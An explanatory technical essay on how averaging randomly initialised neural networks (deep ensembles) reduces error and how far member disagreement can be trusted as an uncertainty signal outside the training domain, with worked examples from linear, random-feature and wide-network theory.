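# Averaging randomly initialised neural networks: what it tells us, and what it hides, outside the training domain

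## What averaging over random starts removes and what it leaves

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks that share the same design and training data and differ only in the random choices made in training. Its users run an input through every network and average the outputs, which is usually more accurate than using a single network. Many engineers also use the amount by which the networks differ on an input to judge how far to trust the prediction. Both uses rest on some short arithmetic about averages, which we can use to work out exactly which errors averaging removes.

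### Training, seeds and members

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image. The input passes through successive layers, each of which multiplies the values it receives by weights and sums the results. The output is either a single number (regression) or a list of probabilities, one for each class (classification). Training starts with random weights. A program then runs a small batch of examples through the network, uses a loss function to measure how far the outputs are from the correct answers, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many passes over the data, in shuffled order, the network fits its examples.

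A random-number generator determines the starting weights and the shuffling of the training data, and a single number, the seed, fixes everything the generator produces. A different seed leads to different final weights, which matters because the resulting networks can also compute different functions. Most modern networks are overparameterised, meaning they have more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, and training stops at one of them.

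*Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) tests how separate these settings are by moving in a straight line from one trained network's weights to another's and recording the loss along the way. When the networks started from different random weights and trained on the same photographs, the loss rose to a barrier in between, so they sat in separate valleys of the loss. When they shared a start and trained on two non-overlapping halves of the photographs, the loss stayed nearly flat. In this experiment, the start did more than the data to decide which valley the training ended in. The networks from different starts also differed more in their mistakes, and their average was more accurate.

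The standard recipe comes from Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. It trains an ensemble of several networks, five by default. Each network, or member, has its own random start and trains on the whole training set in its own shuffled order. Bagging, an older method, instead trains each member on a random sample of the data drawn with replacement, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their results worse. For classification, the ensemble's output is the average of the members' probabilities. For regression, each member produces a prediction and an estimate of the noise variance around it, and the ensemble's total variance is the average of the noise estimates plus the variance among the predictions. The original recipe also had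 an optional step that added slightly perturbed copies of the examples. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, omit this step and define the method as averaging the predictions of networks with the same architecture and training data but different seeds.

### Leaving the training domain, and two hopes

The training domain is the region of possible inputs that the training data covers. For a network trained on temperatures between 0 and 40 degrees, 60 degrees is outside it. The boundary is harder to define for images, so people usually call inputs from a different source than the training data out-of-distribution (OOD), as opposed to in-distribution. Google PAIR's interactive explainer *From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles* uses a classifier of handwritten digits. This classifier can only distribute probability over the ten digits, so it may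 classify a drawing of a shoe as a "2" with 100% confidence.

People hope that averaging a deep ensemble will improve its predictions, and that disagreement among its members will show where the training data provide little guidance. The simplified argument for the second hope is that training constrains the members only near the training data. Farther away, their predictions can differ freely, so the members will contradict one another and their average will be less confident than any one of them. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, and Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, both presented this intuition as a hypothesis, tested it on images and came to doubt it.

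The reasoning has a logical gap. The networks can differ far from the training data because the data does not constrain them there, but they share a design, a training method and the data itself, any of which might push them all the same way.

### The average against its members

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, gave the identity on which the first hope rests. Take one input with true value y. Let the members predict f₁, f₂, …, f_M, and let f̄ be the average of these predictions. Each member's error splits into two steps, from the member to the average and from the average to the truth:

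fᵢ − y = (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − y)

Square both sides:

(fᵢ − y)² = (fᵢ − f̄)² + (f̄ − y)² + 2(fᵢ − f̄)(f̄ − y)

Now average over the members. The last term vanishes, because deviations from an average sum to zero. What remains, rearranged, is

(f̄ − y)² = average of (fᵢ − y)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)²

The squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the members minus the variance among the members. Krogh and Vedelsby call this variance term the ambiguity. The derivation needs no assumption about where the members come from or how the input relates to the training data. It also holds for unequal weights, provided they sum to one, as *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) shows line by line. Because a variance is never negative, the squared error of the average is never larger than the members' average squared error, inside the training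 domain or outside it, though it can be larger than the best member's.

Suppose three members predict 9, 10 and 11.

| True value | Members' squared errors | Their average | Variance among members | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 20 | 121, 100, 81 | 100.67 | 0.67 | 100 |

Averaging removes the whole error in the first row but only 0.67 out of 100.67 in the second. The variance is the same in both rows because its formula does not include the true value. Krogh and Vedelsby counted this as an advantage, since one can compute the variance on any input without knowing the true value, but it also makes the variance hard to interpret.

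The members' average squared error is at least as large as the variance of their predictions, so wide disagreement proves that the members are, on average, far off. Their average prediction may still be accurate. For example, predictions of 0, 10 and 20 have a variance of 66.7, but if the truth is 10, their average is exactly right. Small disagreement proves nothing about the error of either the members or their average. Krogh and Vedelsby wrote that "a low ambiguity does not necessarily imply a low error", and they described the case that matters most here, in which the members of a strongly biased ensemble implement very similar functions and so agree even on inputs outside the training set.

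Their own small experiment was still encouraging. Five networks learned a square wave from 200 random examples, and the ambiguity followed the error closely, though not perfectly. In a second test, they started with one training example and repeatedly added the input, from 800 random candidates, on which the networks disagreed most. The resulting ensemble predicted better than one trained on randomly added examples. So disagreement helped show where the function was still unknown, at least for a one-dimensional curve and for candidates from the interval under study.

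### What more members can and cannot do

The identity describes one particular set of members. To see what happens as the set grows, keep the training data fixed and imagine training with an unlimited supply of seeds. For a given input, the resulting predictions have a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. An ensemble of M members is a random draw of M of these predictions. Its average is therefore, in expectation, μ, and it varies around μ with variance σ²/M. The distance from μ to the truth is the shared error, the error that would remain with infinitely many members. Hence

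expected squared error of the average = (shared error)² + σ²/M

and if the outcome is itself noisy, the variance of that noise comes on top.

With a shared error of 3 and σ = 1, one member has an expected squared error of 9 + 1 = 10. Averaging five members reduces it to 9.2 and averaging a hundred reduces it to 9.01, but no number of members brings it below 9. If the shared error were zero, these three figures would be 1, 0.2 and 0.01, and training a hundred networks would be worthwhile. In practice, most of the gain comes from the first few members. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' error rate fell from 22.2% with one member to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten.

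The two formulas give the same result. A single member's expected squared error is 10. The expected variance of five members around their own average is 0.8, slightly less than σ² because that average is calculated from the same five members. Subtracting 0.8 from 10 gives 9.2 again.

Textbooks often give a version with a third term, which dates back to Ueda and Nakano (1996). *DICE* (2021) writes it as bias² + variance/M + (1 − 1/M) × covariance, where the expectation is over possible training sets as well as seeds. All members of a deep ensemble train on the same data, so an unlucky sample pushes them all in the same direction, which produces covariance between members. Suppose changing the training set moves the infinite-member average with variance 4, changing the seed adds variance 1, and there is no bias. Then each member has variance 5, any two members have covariance 4, and the formula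 gives 5/5 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.2 for five members. This is again a fixed part, 4, plus 1/5. For anyone with only one training set, the data is held fixed and the fixed part belongs to the shared error.

The shared error therefore includes error from the limits of what the network design can represent, from the training method's bias towards some of the functions that fit the data, and from accidents in the data, so not all of it comes from a badly chosen model.

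### Spread and standard error

The spread, σ, is the standard deviation of the members' predictions for one input. It indicates how far from the average one more member's prediction would probably fall if that member were trained from a new seed. The spread is easily confused with the standard error of the average, which is σ/√M for M members and indicates how close the ensemble's average probably is to the average of infinitely many members.

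As the ensemble grows, the spread of its predictions settles towards a fixed value, while the standard error of their average shrinks towards zero. In the example with a shared error of 3 and σ = 1, a hundred members have a standard error of 0.1, so the average lies about thirty standard errors from the truth. The usual error bar of two standard errors would miss the truth, and training more networks would make the bar narrower. Using the spread as the error bar is more cautious, but the truth here still lies three spreads from the average.

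Krogh and Vedelsby's identity divides the sum of squared deviations from the mean by M, which gives a variance of 0.67 for the predictions 9, 10 and 11. To estimate σ² for future seeds from so few members, we divide by M − 1 instead, which gives 1. With five members, dividing by M − 1 makes the variance a quarter larger, but an estimate from five draws is rough either way.

### The same split for class probabilities

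A classifier's output is a list of probabilities, and the usual measure of how undecided such a list is is its entropy, −Σ p log₂ p. It is zero when one class has all the probability. For two classes it reaches its maximum, one bit, at fifty-fifty. The decomposition that matches the one for numbers, in the form Xia and Bouganis give it, is

entropy of the average = average entropy of the members + mutual information

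The mutual information measures disagreement between the members. It equals the average divergence of their probabilities from the ensemble's, is never negative, and is zero exactly when all members output the same probabilities. The name comes from information theory. The quantity is how much one would learn about the label, on average, from being told which member is right. With two classes, A and B, the possibilities are as follows.

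| Probability that members give to A | Entropy of the average (bits) | Average entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% from every member | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 99% from half, 1% from the other half | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 50% from every member | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The middle row matches the second hope, since the members are each confident but in different classes. The first row is the dangerous one. If the true class is B, every member is confidently wrong, yet the mutual information is zero and the entropy of the average is as low as it would be if A were right. No quantity computed from these outputs can distinguish the case where B is right from the case where A is.

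When networks output class probabilities, the measure of error determines whether their average is guaranteed to do at least as well as the members' mean. The Brier score is the squared distance between the stated probabilities and a list with a 1 at the true class and 0 elsewhere. As Abe and colleagues note, the identity holds exactly for this score, so the average's score equals the members' mean score minus the variance of their probabilities. The average is also never worse than the members' mean under the logarithmic loss or any other strictly convex loss. This guarantee does not extend to the share of correct labels, which is not a convex loss. For example, if three members choosing between two classes give the true class probabilities of 51%, 51% and 0%, two of them are right, but their average of 34% picks the wrong class.

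The division of error into a part that averaging leaves unchanged and a part that shrinks as 1/M is specific to squared error. *Ensembling over Classifiers* (2022) shows that under other losses averaging can also change the bias, in either direction, although the bias decreased in the paper's experiments.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, define aleatoric uncertainty as the inherent randomness of the outcome given the input, which more data would not reduce. The roll of a fair die has only this kind. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model, and more data, a better model or a better learning method can reduce it. Researchers commonly use the average entropy to measure aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information to measure epistemic uncertainty. For regression, they use the members' average noise estimate for aleatoric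 uncertainty and the variance among the members' predictions for epistemic uncertainty.

Jain and Bates give the more favourable account of how much of the epistemic part different seeds capture. They trained ensembles on four classification tasks, two using photographs, one using skin lesions and one using news articles. They then randomly reweighted the training examples several times and trained a new ensemble on each reweighted set to separate the effect of the seed from the effect of the data. The data part was between 0.21 and 0.55 times as large as the seed part. An ordinary deep ensemble's mutual information ranked the test inputs much as the seed part did, with rank correlations from 0.87 to 0.96. They conclude that deep ensembles work because they capture the larger component.

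Both components, however, measure how much predictions change on retraining, so neither includes an error that every retraining repeats. The proof that links Jain and Bates's estimate to the ideal Bayesian quantity assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the true probabilities exactly, an assumption they call tenuous for deep networks.

Jiménez and colleagues constructed an example that shows the omission. Their one-dimensional function oscillates steeply on the left, with almost no noise, and is smooth but noisy on the right. On the left, regularisation (techniques that favour simpler functions) kept the ensemble from following the oscillations, so the error was large, but the spread stayed small. The members' noise estimates grew to absorb the misfit, so the shared error was counted as aleatoric, as if it were irreducible. This happened inside the training domain, where the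 misfit was at least visible in the training data. Jiménez and colleagues advise treating an ensemble's epistemic estimate as a lower bound and checking for bias separately.

In partial reply, *Can we trust our models?* (2026) grants that the dispersion of a well-calibrated model of this type cannot encode bias, but argues that one can still trust such a model locally, where its stated confidence matches how often its predictions are right. This defence is reasonable for inputs like those on which someone has checked the calibration, but less helpful for an input unlike any of them. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) raises a sharper doubt, that disagreement reflects the training procedure more than what remains unknown.

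For an input outside the training domain, we therefore need to measure whether the shared error grows and whether the spread grows with it. Suppose that inside the domain the shared error is 0.3 and the spread is 0.1, and that further out the shared error rises to 3. If the spread rises to 1, the tenfold increase is a good reason to distrust the prediction, even though averaging does almost nothing to correct it. If the spread stays at 0.1, the prediction is just as wrong but looks as safe as before. Both outcomes are mathematically possible, and which one occurs depends on the kind of model, how it was trained and the direction in which the input lies from the training data.

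## Linear and random-feature models, where the spread can be calculated

Measuring the spread of a neural network's predictions at an input normally requires training several ensemble members and comparing them. For a linear model, a little algebra gives both the spread and the members' average. Robin Young's preprint *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* bases much of its case against ensemble disagreement on this algebra. Very wide networks behave much like linear models during training, so the results extend beyond linear models.

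### Weights that training never moves

A linear model multiplies each number in the input by a weight and adds up the results. Take a model with two input numbers and a single training example, the input (1, 0) with label 3. The prediction for an input (x₁, x₂) is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which for the training example is just w₁. Gradient descent shifts each weight according to its effect on the error, so w₁ moves from its random starting value to 3. The training input has a zero in the second position, so w₂ has no effect on the error and keeps its random starting value.

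Suppose the starting weights come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation α. After training, every member has w₁ = 3 and its own random w₂.

At the input (0, 1), each member predicts its own w₂, so the predictions average 0 with a spread of α, whatever the true value is. If the true value is 5, the shared error is 5. With α = 0.1, the predictions cluster within a few tenths of 0, which suggests little uncertainty, although the true value is fifty spreads away. With α = 10, the true value is only half a spread away, and the wide spread appropriately suggests high uncertainty. The data and the shared error are the same in both cases.

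At (2, 0), every member predicts 6, so the spread is zero, because w₂ is multiplied by zero. If the true response keeps rising in a straight line, 6 is correct. If it levels off at 3, every member is wrong by 3. The spread stays zero for any α and at points farther out, such as (100, 0), where every member predicts 300.

The general result, which is Theorem 6 in the preprint, covers n training examples and d weights, with d larger than n. Write the training inputs as the rows of a table X and the labels as a list y. Every step of gradient descent is a weighted sum of training inputs, so training can only move the weights along those inputs and combinations of them. If w₀ is the list of starting weights and the labels contain no noise, training ends at

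w = P_N w₀ + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

and the variance of the members' predictions at an input x is

α²‖P_N x‖²

P_N is a projection that removes from a list of numbers every part that can be built from the training inputs and keeps the rest. The bars denote length, so ‖P_N x‖ is the length of the part of x that points in directions absent from the training data. In the example, P_N leaves (0, 1) unchanged, with length 1, and reduces (2, 0) to (0, 0), with length 0.

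The variance does not depend on the labels, so two training sets with the same inputs and completely different labels would produce the same spread everywhere, however smooth or erratic the functions that generated those labels.

Averaged over infinitely many members, the random starts cancel and leave Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, the shortest weight vector that fits the data. A single linear model that starts with all its weights at zero learns exactly this solution, so averaging linear models only removes the noise that their random starts added. With α = 10 and a true value of 5 at (0, 1), one member has an expected squared error of 25 + 100 = 125, five members have 45, and an unlimited number have 25, the same as the single model that starts from zero.

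Young checked the variance formula on a model with 60 weights and 20 training examples, using ensembles of 256 members and eleven values of α from about 0.03 to 10. The median relative error was 1.9%. A variance estimated from 256 values has a chance error of about 9%, and the experiment had ten repeats, so the match is about as close as expected. This result confirms the algebra but doesn't show that a real network behaves this way.

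### The right pattern at an arbitrary size

A Bayesian calculation shows how large the spread should be. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible true weights, and keeps only the weights that fit the data. If each true weight comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, the variance that remains at x is τ²‖P_N x‖². The ensemble's variance is (α/τ)² times this. That factor can take any positive value, because engineers choose α to make training work well rather than to represent their uncertainty about the true weights. In Young's simulation, the two variances were equal only when α equalled τ.

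This is a convincing argument against reading the spread as an amount of uncertainty, but the spread can still be used to rank inputs. The factor is the same for every input, so the ensemble gives exactly the same ranking as the Bayesian calculation. That ranking is enough to choose the most uncertain 5% of inputs to send to a human, and any α above zero produces it.

But the ranking is only as good as the prior, which treats all directions alike. Suppose the training data don't constrain the weights in two directions, and the true weight is typically around 0.1 in the first and around 10 in the second. The ensemble has the same spread for equal steps in either direction, although errors would be about a hundred times larger in the second.

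A better α does not help at (2, 0) either. The Bayesian variance there is also zero, because the prior contains only straight-line responses and the training example determines the slope. A well-chosen α corrects the size of a nonzero spread, but it cannot create spread to reflect a possibility that the model cannot represent.

### Members that all learn the same hedge

Disagreement remains after training in the linear model because many settings of the weights fit the data equally well. Theorem 5 in the same preprint covers the opposite case, in which there is a single best solution and training reaches it from practically every seed.

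The example has two possible inputs, 0 and 1, and a fair coin that is flipped once and kept hidden. Labels at input 0 are random and unrelated to the coin, while a label at input 1 matches it 90% of the time. The task is to predict a label at input 1 from observations at input 0 alone. A few labels from input 1 would soon reveal how the coin landed, but no number of labels from input 0 would help. Young uses this to argue against the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data removes, since the uncertainty about the coin is plainly epistemic.

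The members in the experiment trained on a long series of small tasks, each with a new hidden coin, rather than on one fixed dataset. In each task a network received twelve uninformative labels, predicted the label at input 1 and then learned what it was. Over many tasks that label is 1 half the time, so the best available prediction is 50%.

The true epistemic uncertainty is 0.3681 nats throughout training (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The mutual information of the eight-member ensemble was 0.231 nats after ten training steps and fell to 0.00035 after 30,000. The table compares the fully trained members with an ensemble that would represent the hidden coin faithfully.

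| Ensemble | Probability of label 1 | Entropy of the average (nats) | Average entropy (nats) | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the hidden coin | 10% from half the members, 90% from the other half | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| Fully trained | about 50% from every member | 0.693 | 0.693 | about 0 |

The theorem assumes that the network can represent the ideal prediction, that this prediction alone has the lowest expected loss, and that training reaches it from nearly every seed. It also assumes a disagreement measure that is bounded, changes smoothly and equals zero when the members agree. The conclusion follows almost immediately from these assumptions, so its practical relevance depends on whether training leads every seed to the same function. Training generally does not do this for an overparameterised deep ensemble trained once on one dataset. Young places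 such ensembles nearer to the linear model, where part of the random initialisation remains after training, and expects practical training, which often stops early, to fall between the two cases.

The failure here is also milder than the one at (2, 0), where the members are confidently wrong. Here their predictions of 50% are well calibrated, and the entropy of their average is at its maximum, so anyone who looks at total uncertainty is fully warned. But the ensemble doesn't show why the uncertainty is high, so its users would conclude that the outcome is inherently random and would not think of collecting labels from input 1.

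Extra data from inside the training domain can even increase the epistemic uncertainty outside it. In another of the preprint's experiments, the true function came from one of two families of curves, which were indistinguishable between −3 and 3 but had different amplitudes beyond that range. As the number of training examples rose from 2 to 32, the uncertainty at an input of 4 due to not knowing the family grew from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats. More data sharpens each family's prediction there, which makes the difference between the two predictions clearer. The increase is small, but it conflicts with the habit of testing an uncertainty estimate by whether it shrinks as the dataset grows.

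### Random features

The models so far take the input numbers as they are. A random-feature model is a step closer to a neural network. It has a hidden layer whose weights are random and stay fixed, and training adjusts only the last layer. With D hidden units, called features, the prediction is

h(x) = (1/√D) × [θ₁φ(ω₁, x) + … + θ_D φ(ω_D, x)]

Here ωᵢ are the random weights of unit i, φ computes the unit's output, and θᵢ is the trained weight on that output. φ often takes a weighted sum of the input and replaces negative results with zero (ReLU). The model is linear in its trained weights, but its predictions can be nonlinear in x.

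*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2025) analyses ensembles of these models. Every member trains on the same N examples, with D greater than N, and draws its own random features. The trained weights start at zero, so unlike in the linear model, no random starting values remain after training, and the members disagree only because their features differ.

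Their central theorem is that the average of infinitely many members equals the prediction of a single model with infinitely many features. To prove it, they split each feature's value at a new input into a part predictable from its values at the training inputs and a remainder. In every member, the predictable part contributes exactly the prediction of that single model, while the remainder's contribution averages to zero across members. In a simulation with six training points, 200 ReLU features per member and 10,000 members, the ensemble average and the single model's prediction were indistinguishable by eye.

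The equality is exact for Gaussian features, whose values at different inputs jointly follow a normal distribution, because the remainder is then independent of the training values. Dern and colleagues also claim it for features where the two are merely uncorrelated, which appears to be too strong. Suppose a feature's training value and remainder are equally likely to be (3, 4), (−3, −4), (4, −3) or (−4, 3). They are uncorrelated, because their products (12, 12, −12 and −12) average to zero. But with a single feature, the contribution to the prediction depends on the ratio of remainder to training value, which is 4/3 or −3/4 and averages 0.29. With D features the average is roughly 0.3/D. The spread shrinks more slowly, as 1/√D, so the equality remains a good approximation for wide members.

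By the theorem, if the members' average is the infinitely wide model's prediction, the spread is the typical distance between one member's prediction and that model's. A large spread therefore indicates that widening the network would change its prediction. It does not necessarily indicate how much uncertainty the data leave about the correct prediction.

For Gaussian features, the variance at x has a simple formula:

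variance = r² × S / (D − N − 1)

S is a number calculated from the training data and is the same for every x. The quantity r² comes from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. A Gaussian process has a kernel, which takes two inputs and specifies how closely the random function's values at those inputs vary together. r² is the variance that remains in the function's value at x once its values at the training inputs are known.

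With N = 6, going from 200 features to 2,000 raises the denominator from 193 to 1,993, so the variance falls about tenfold and the spread about threefold. The average prediction and the shared error stay the same. If the shared error is 3 and the spread is 1 with 200 features, the truth is three spreads from the average. With 2,000 features it is nearly ten spreads away, although we have no new information about the function.

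The formula also covers the earlier example with one training input. If each feature is a random weighted sum of the two input numbers, with normally distributed weights, the spread at (0, 1) is 3/√(D − 2), or 0.21 with 200 features and 0.067 with 2,000. The 3 is the training label, so a label of 30 would make the spread ten times larger. At (2, 0), r² is zero and every member again predicts 6. The starting scale α no longer matters, but the size of the spread still depends on an engineering choice, which is now the width.

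If the features were Gaussian, width would rescale the variance by the same factor at every input, so the ranking would again stay the same. But ReLU features are not Gaussian, and when the inputs have few dimensions, a ReLU unit's values at enough training inputs determine its weights and therefore its value everywhere else. The remainder is then far from independent of those training values, and the variance includes a factor that changes from input to input. Dern and colleagues constructed a small case in which two inputs with equal r² have ensemble variances that differ by a factor of 16/9. In their simulation with six points and 200 ReLU features, the ensemble variance and r² followed visibly different curves.

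This weakens the argument that the spread at least ranks inputs as a Bayesian would. The ensemble may still rank actual errors no worse than the Gaussian process, which is only a benchmark and may have an unsuitable kernel. The theory also omits feature learning, and when the researchers trained full networks on house prices, pairs of large ensembles unexpectedly made more similar errors than pairs of large single networks.

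### Both sources of randomness in a wide network

In an ordinary network, training starts from random weights in every layer. *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald, 2022) studies very wide networks, where each weight needs to move only slightly to fit the data. The output therefore changes almost linearly with the weights, and the network behaves like a linear model whose features are the derivatives of its output with respect to each weight, evaluated at the initial weights. The neural tangent kernel of two inputs is the dot product of their features.

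After training on squared error, the prediction of this linearised network is

f(x) = f₀(x) + Q(x)(y − f₀(X))

The function f₀ is the output of the untrained network, so y − f₀(X) lists the corrections needed on the training examples. Q(x) is a row of numbers, calculated from the kernel, that determines how much each correction changes the output at x. If the kernel values between x and the training inputs are all close to zero, the trained network's output at x stays close to f₀(x).

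In the limit of infinite width, Q(x) is the same for every seed. Members then differ only in f₀(x) − Q(x)f₀(X), the part of the random starting function that remains after training has cancelled it on the data. This expression doesn't depend on the labels either, and the leftover weights in the linear model are its simplest case. At finite width, the derivatives also differ between seeds, so Q(x) varies too. The extra variance this adds shrinks in proportion to 1/width.

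Kobayashi and colleagues trained 300 networks on points arranged in a star on a plane. Variance between the networks due to the starting function depended on the distance to the training points, while variance due to the kernel depended on the angle to them.

They then removed each source from trained image classifiers. To remove the starting function, they subtracted each network's untrained output from its prediction. To remove differences in the kernel, they gave all members the same starting weights and added the output of a different untrained network to each. They used the AUROC to measure how well the variance detected unfamiliar images. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image has a higher variance than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The results below are for ensembles of five small networks, trained on either handwritten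 digits or CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles.

| Source of disagreement | Trained on digits, shown clothing | Trained on CIFAR-10, shown house numbers | Trained on CIFAR-10, shown scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.974 | 0.557 | 0.884 |
| Starting function only | 0.988 | 0.455 | 0.864 |
| Kernel only | 0.924 | 0.554 | 0.791 |

Keeping only the starting function improved detection in the first column and reduced it to below chance in the second. The training images and the unfamiliar images were the same within each column, so the changes came from how the networks started. This supports Young's view that disagreement depends heavily on the training procedure, though the size of the effect varies. For a larger modern network trained with the usual classification loss, the three versions' detection scores differed by at most 0.01 on every set of unfamiliar images.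 When the same network was trained on squared error, removing the kernel differences lowered the score by up to 0.05.

If members disagree less as they grow wider, larger members might make a worse ensemble for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Kobayashi, von Oswald and Grewe (2021), in *On the reversed bias-variance tradeoff in deep ensembles*, report that enlarging members that were already heavily overparameterised worsened common measures of OOD detection and calibration. Longer training had a similar effect, which suggests stopping early. Shrinking disagreement is a natural explanation for both effects, but the ensemble's test loss also rose. The random-feature theory does not predict that rise for squared error, because in that theory the ensemble average hardly depends on the members' width. Something else must change as those networks grow, such as the features they learn or the way their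 loss responds to overconfidence.

### Choosing the random start on purpose

If the problem is that the random start has no meaning, one remedy is to draw the starting weights from the same distribution as the true weights. In the noise-free linear model, this only requires setting α = τ. Each trained member is then an exact random draw from the posterior, so the ensemble's spread matches the Bayesian spread in size as well as in pattern.

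*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) extends this idea to neural networks. Each member is the sum of a trainable network and a fixed random network. The trainable network is trained so that the sum fits the data. Away from the data, nothing forces it to cancel the fixed network, so the members still differ there in a way the designer has chosen. Osband and colleagues also train each member on its own resampled version of the data, and support the method with an analysis of the linear case and small experiments.

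He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, connect this approach to the formula for wide networks. An ordinary deep ensemble trained on squared error does not correspond to a Gaussian process conditioned on the data, even at infinite width, because f₀(x) − Q(x)f₀(X) involves two different kernels. One describes how the starting function varies, and the other, the neural tangent kernel, determines the corrections. If the two were the same, the variance of this expression would be exactly the Gaussian-process variance. He et al. make them match by adding a random untrainable function to each member. They prove that the resulting ensemble's predictions are more conservative than a standard ensemble's in the infinite-width limit, and their finite networks did better than standard ensembles in several OOD tests.

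The addition can also produce a warning where the linear model had none. Give each member of the earlier example a fixed random function g, which may bend, and train the sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + g(x₁, x₂) on the single example. Training now sets w₁ to 3 − g(1, 0), so the prediction at (2, 0) is

6 + g(2, 0) − 2g(1, 0)

If g were a straight line through the origin, the last two terms would cancel. Otherwise the members disagree. Suppose the values of g at the two inputs are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The spread at (2, 0) is then √5, about 2.2, and a true value of 3 lies 1.3 spreads from the average. The average is still 6, so the prediction is no better than before. The spread also depends on how much the designer let g vary, and a single label at (1, 0) is almost no help in choosing that amount.

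## Fitted curves beyond the ends of their data

The best-known picture in favour of deep ensembles shows a curve fitted to noisy samples of y = x³, with a grey band around it. Hernández-Lobato and Adams (2015), in *Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks*, made the data by drawing 20 random inputs between −4 and 4, cubing them and adding normal noise with a standard deviation of 3. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues reused the task and plotted their networks' predictions out to about −6 and 6, with the band extending three standard deviations on each side.

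Their figure has four panels. In the first, the band comes only from the spread of five networks trained on squared error. The second shows a single network that also learns the noise variance, and the third adds slightly perturbed training examples. The fourth combines five such networks, so its band includes both the learned noise and the spread. That band is narrow around the data and widens past the last points, although the training did not specify where the data end. This understandably persuaded readers, since a careful person would draw a similar band by hand.

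Lakshminarayanan and colleagues concluded that combining networks helps most far from the data, and that learning the variance works better than using the spread of the networks' predictions alone, which they described as a common heuristic. So the famous band includes both the networks' disagreement and the variance they learned. To judge how far we can trust either part, we need to know what the networks do beyond the last data point.

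### Why the members leave along straight lines

The networks in this example use ReLU units. With a single input, a unit's output is zero on one side of a threshold and a sloping straight line on the other. A network with one hidden layer adds up these shapes, so 100 hidden units give a curve made of straight pieces with at most 100 bends. Between −4 and 4, training can place the bends so that the curve approximates a cubic. Beyond 4, the network would need more bends to keep following the cubic, but having them there would not reduce the error on any training example.

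A few bends may lie beyond the training data by chance. If a unit outputs zero for every training input, its weights keep their random starting values, as w₂ did in the linear model. When the unit switches on beyond the data, it bends the curve in a direction that depends only on the seed. But the number of units is finite, so the prediction is a straight line after the last bend.

The same holds for deeper networks and for inputs with many dimensions. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (2020) proves that the output of any feedforward ReLU network approaches a straight line along every ray from the origin. The proof covers only the limit at large distances, so it doesn't show how far out the line begins.

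In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove that, for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the slope of the prediction along any ray approaches a constant that depends on the training data and the direction. The difference between the slope and this constant shrinks in proportion to one over the distance. The theorem assumes training on squared error in the regime where the neural tangent kernel describes training exactly, that is, with infinite width, suitably scaled random starting weights and infinitesimal steps.

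Xu and colleagues also tested ordinary networks with two or four layers, in over 2,000 combinations of task, data range and training settings. They followed each trained network along 5,000 random directions, starting at the edge of the data and continuing for ten times the data's range, and fitted a straight line to its predictions. In more than 96% of cases, the line explained over 99% of the variation. This is slightly weaker evidence of straightness than it sounds, because a line fitted to a parabola over the same stretch would explain about 96%. The result rules out anything as curved as a parabola, but the predictions could still bend somewhat near the data.

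Straight-line extrapolation is correct when the true function is a straight line along each ray. Xu and colleagues prove that their idealised network learns a linear function everywhere, given enough data surrounding the origin in all directions. When they held one input constant in training, or restricted some inputs to one sign, the extrapolation error was much larger.

### How a widening band can get worse

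In an idealised ensemble for the cubic, every member passes through the correct value of 64 at x = 4 and continues in a straight line. The members' slopes average 48, the cubic's slope at that point, with a standard deviation of 5. The example is invented, but the arithmetic applies to any ensemble of this shape.

| Input | True value | Average prediction | Shared error | Spread | Shared error ÷ spread |
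|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 125 | 112 | 13 | 5 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 216 | 160 | 56 | 10 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 352 | 648 | 30 | 21.6 |
| 20 | 8,000 | 832 | 7,168 | 80 | 89.6 |

At a distance d beyond the last data point, the spread is 5d and the shared error is 12d² + d³. The band keeps widening, but the error grows faster, so a band of three spreads no longer contains the true curve beyond about x = 5.1.

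How good a band looks in a demonstration like this depends partly on where the plot stops. If the slopes varied twice as much, with a standard deviation of 10, the band would contain the true curve until about x = 6.1, and a plot that ended at x = 6 would look like a complete success. At x = 10, however, the spread would be 60 and the error would still be 648.

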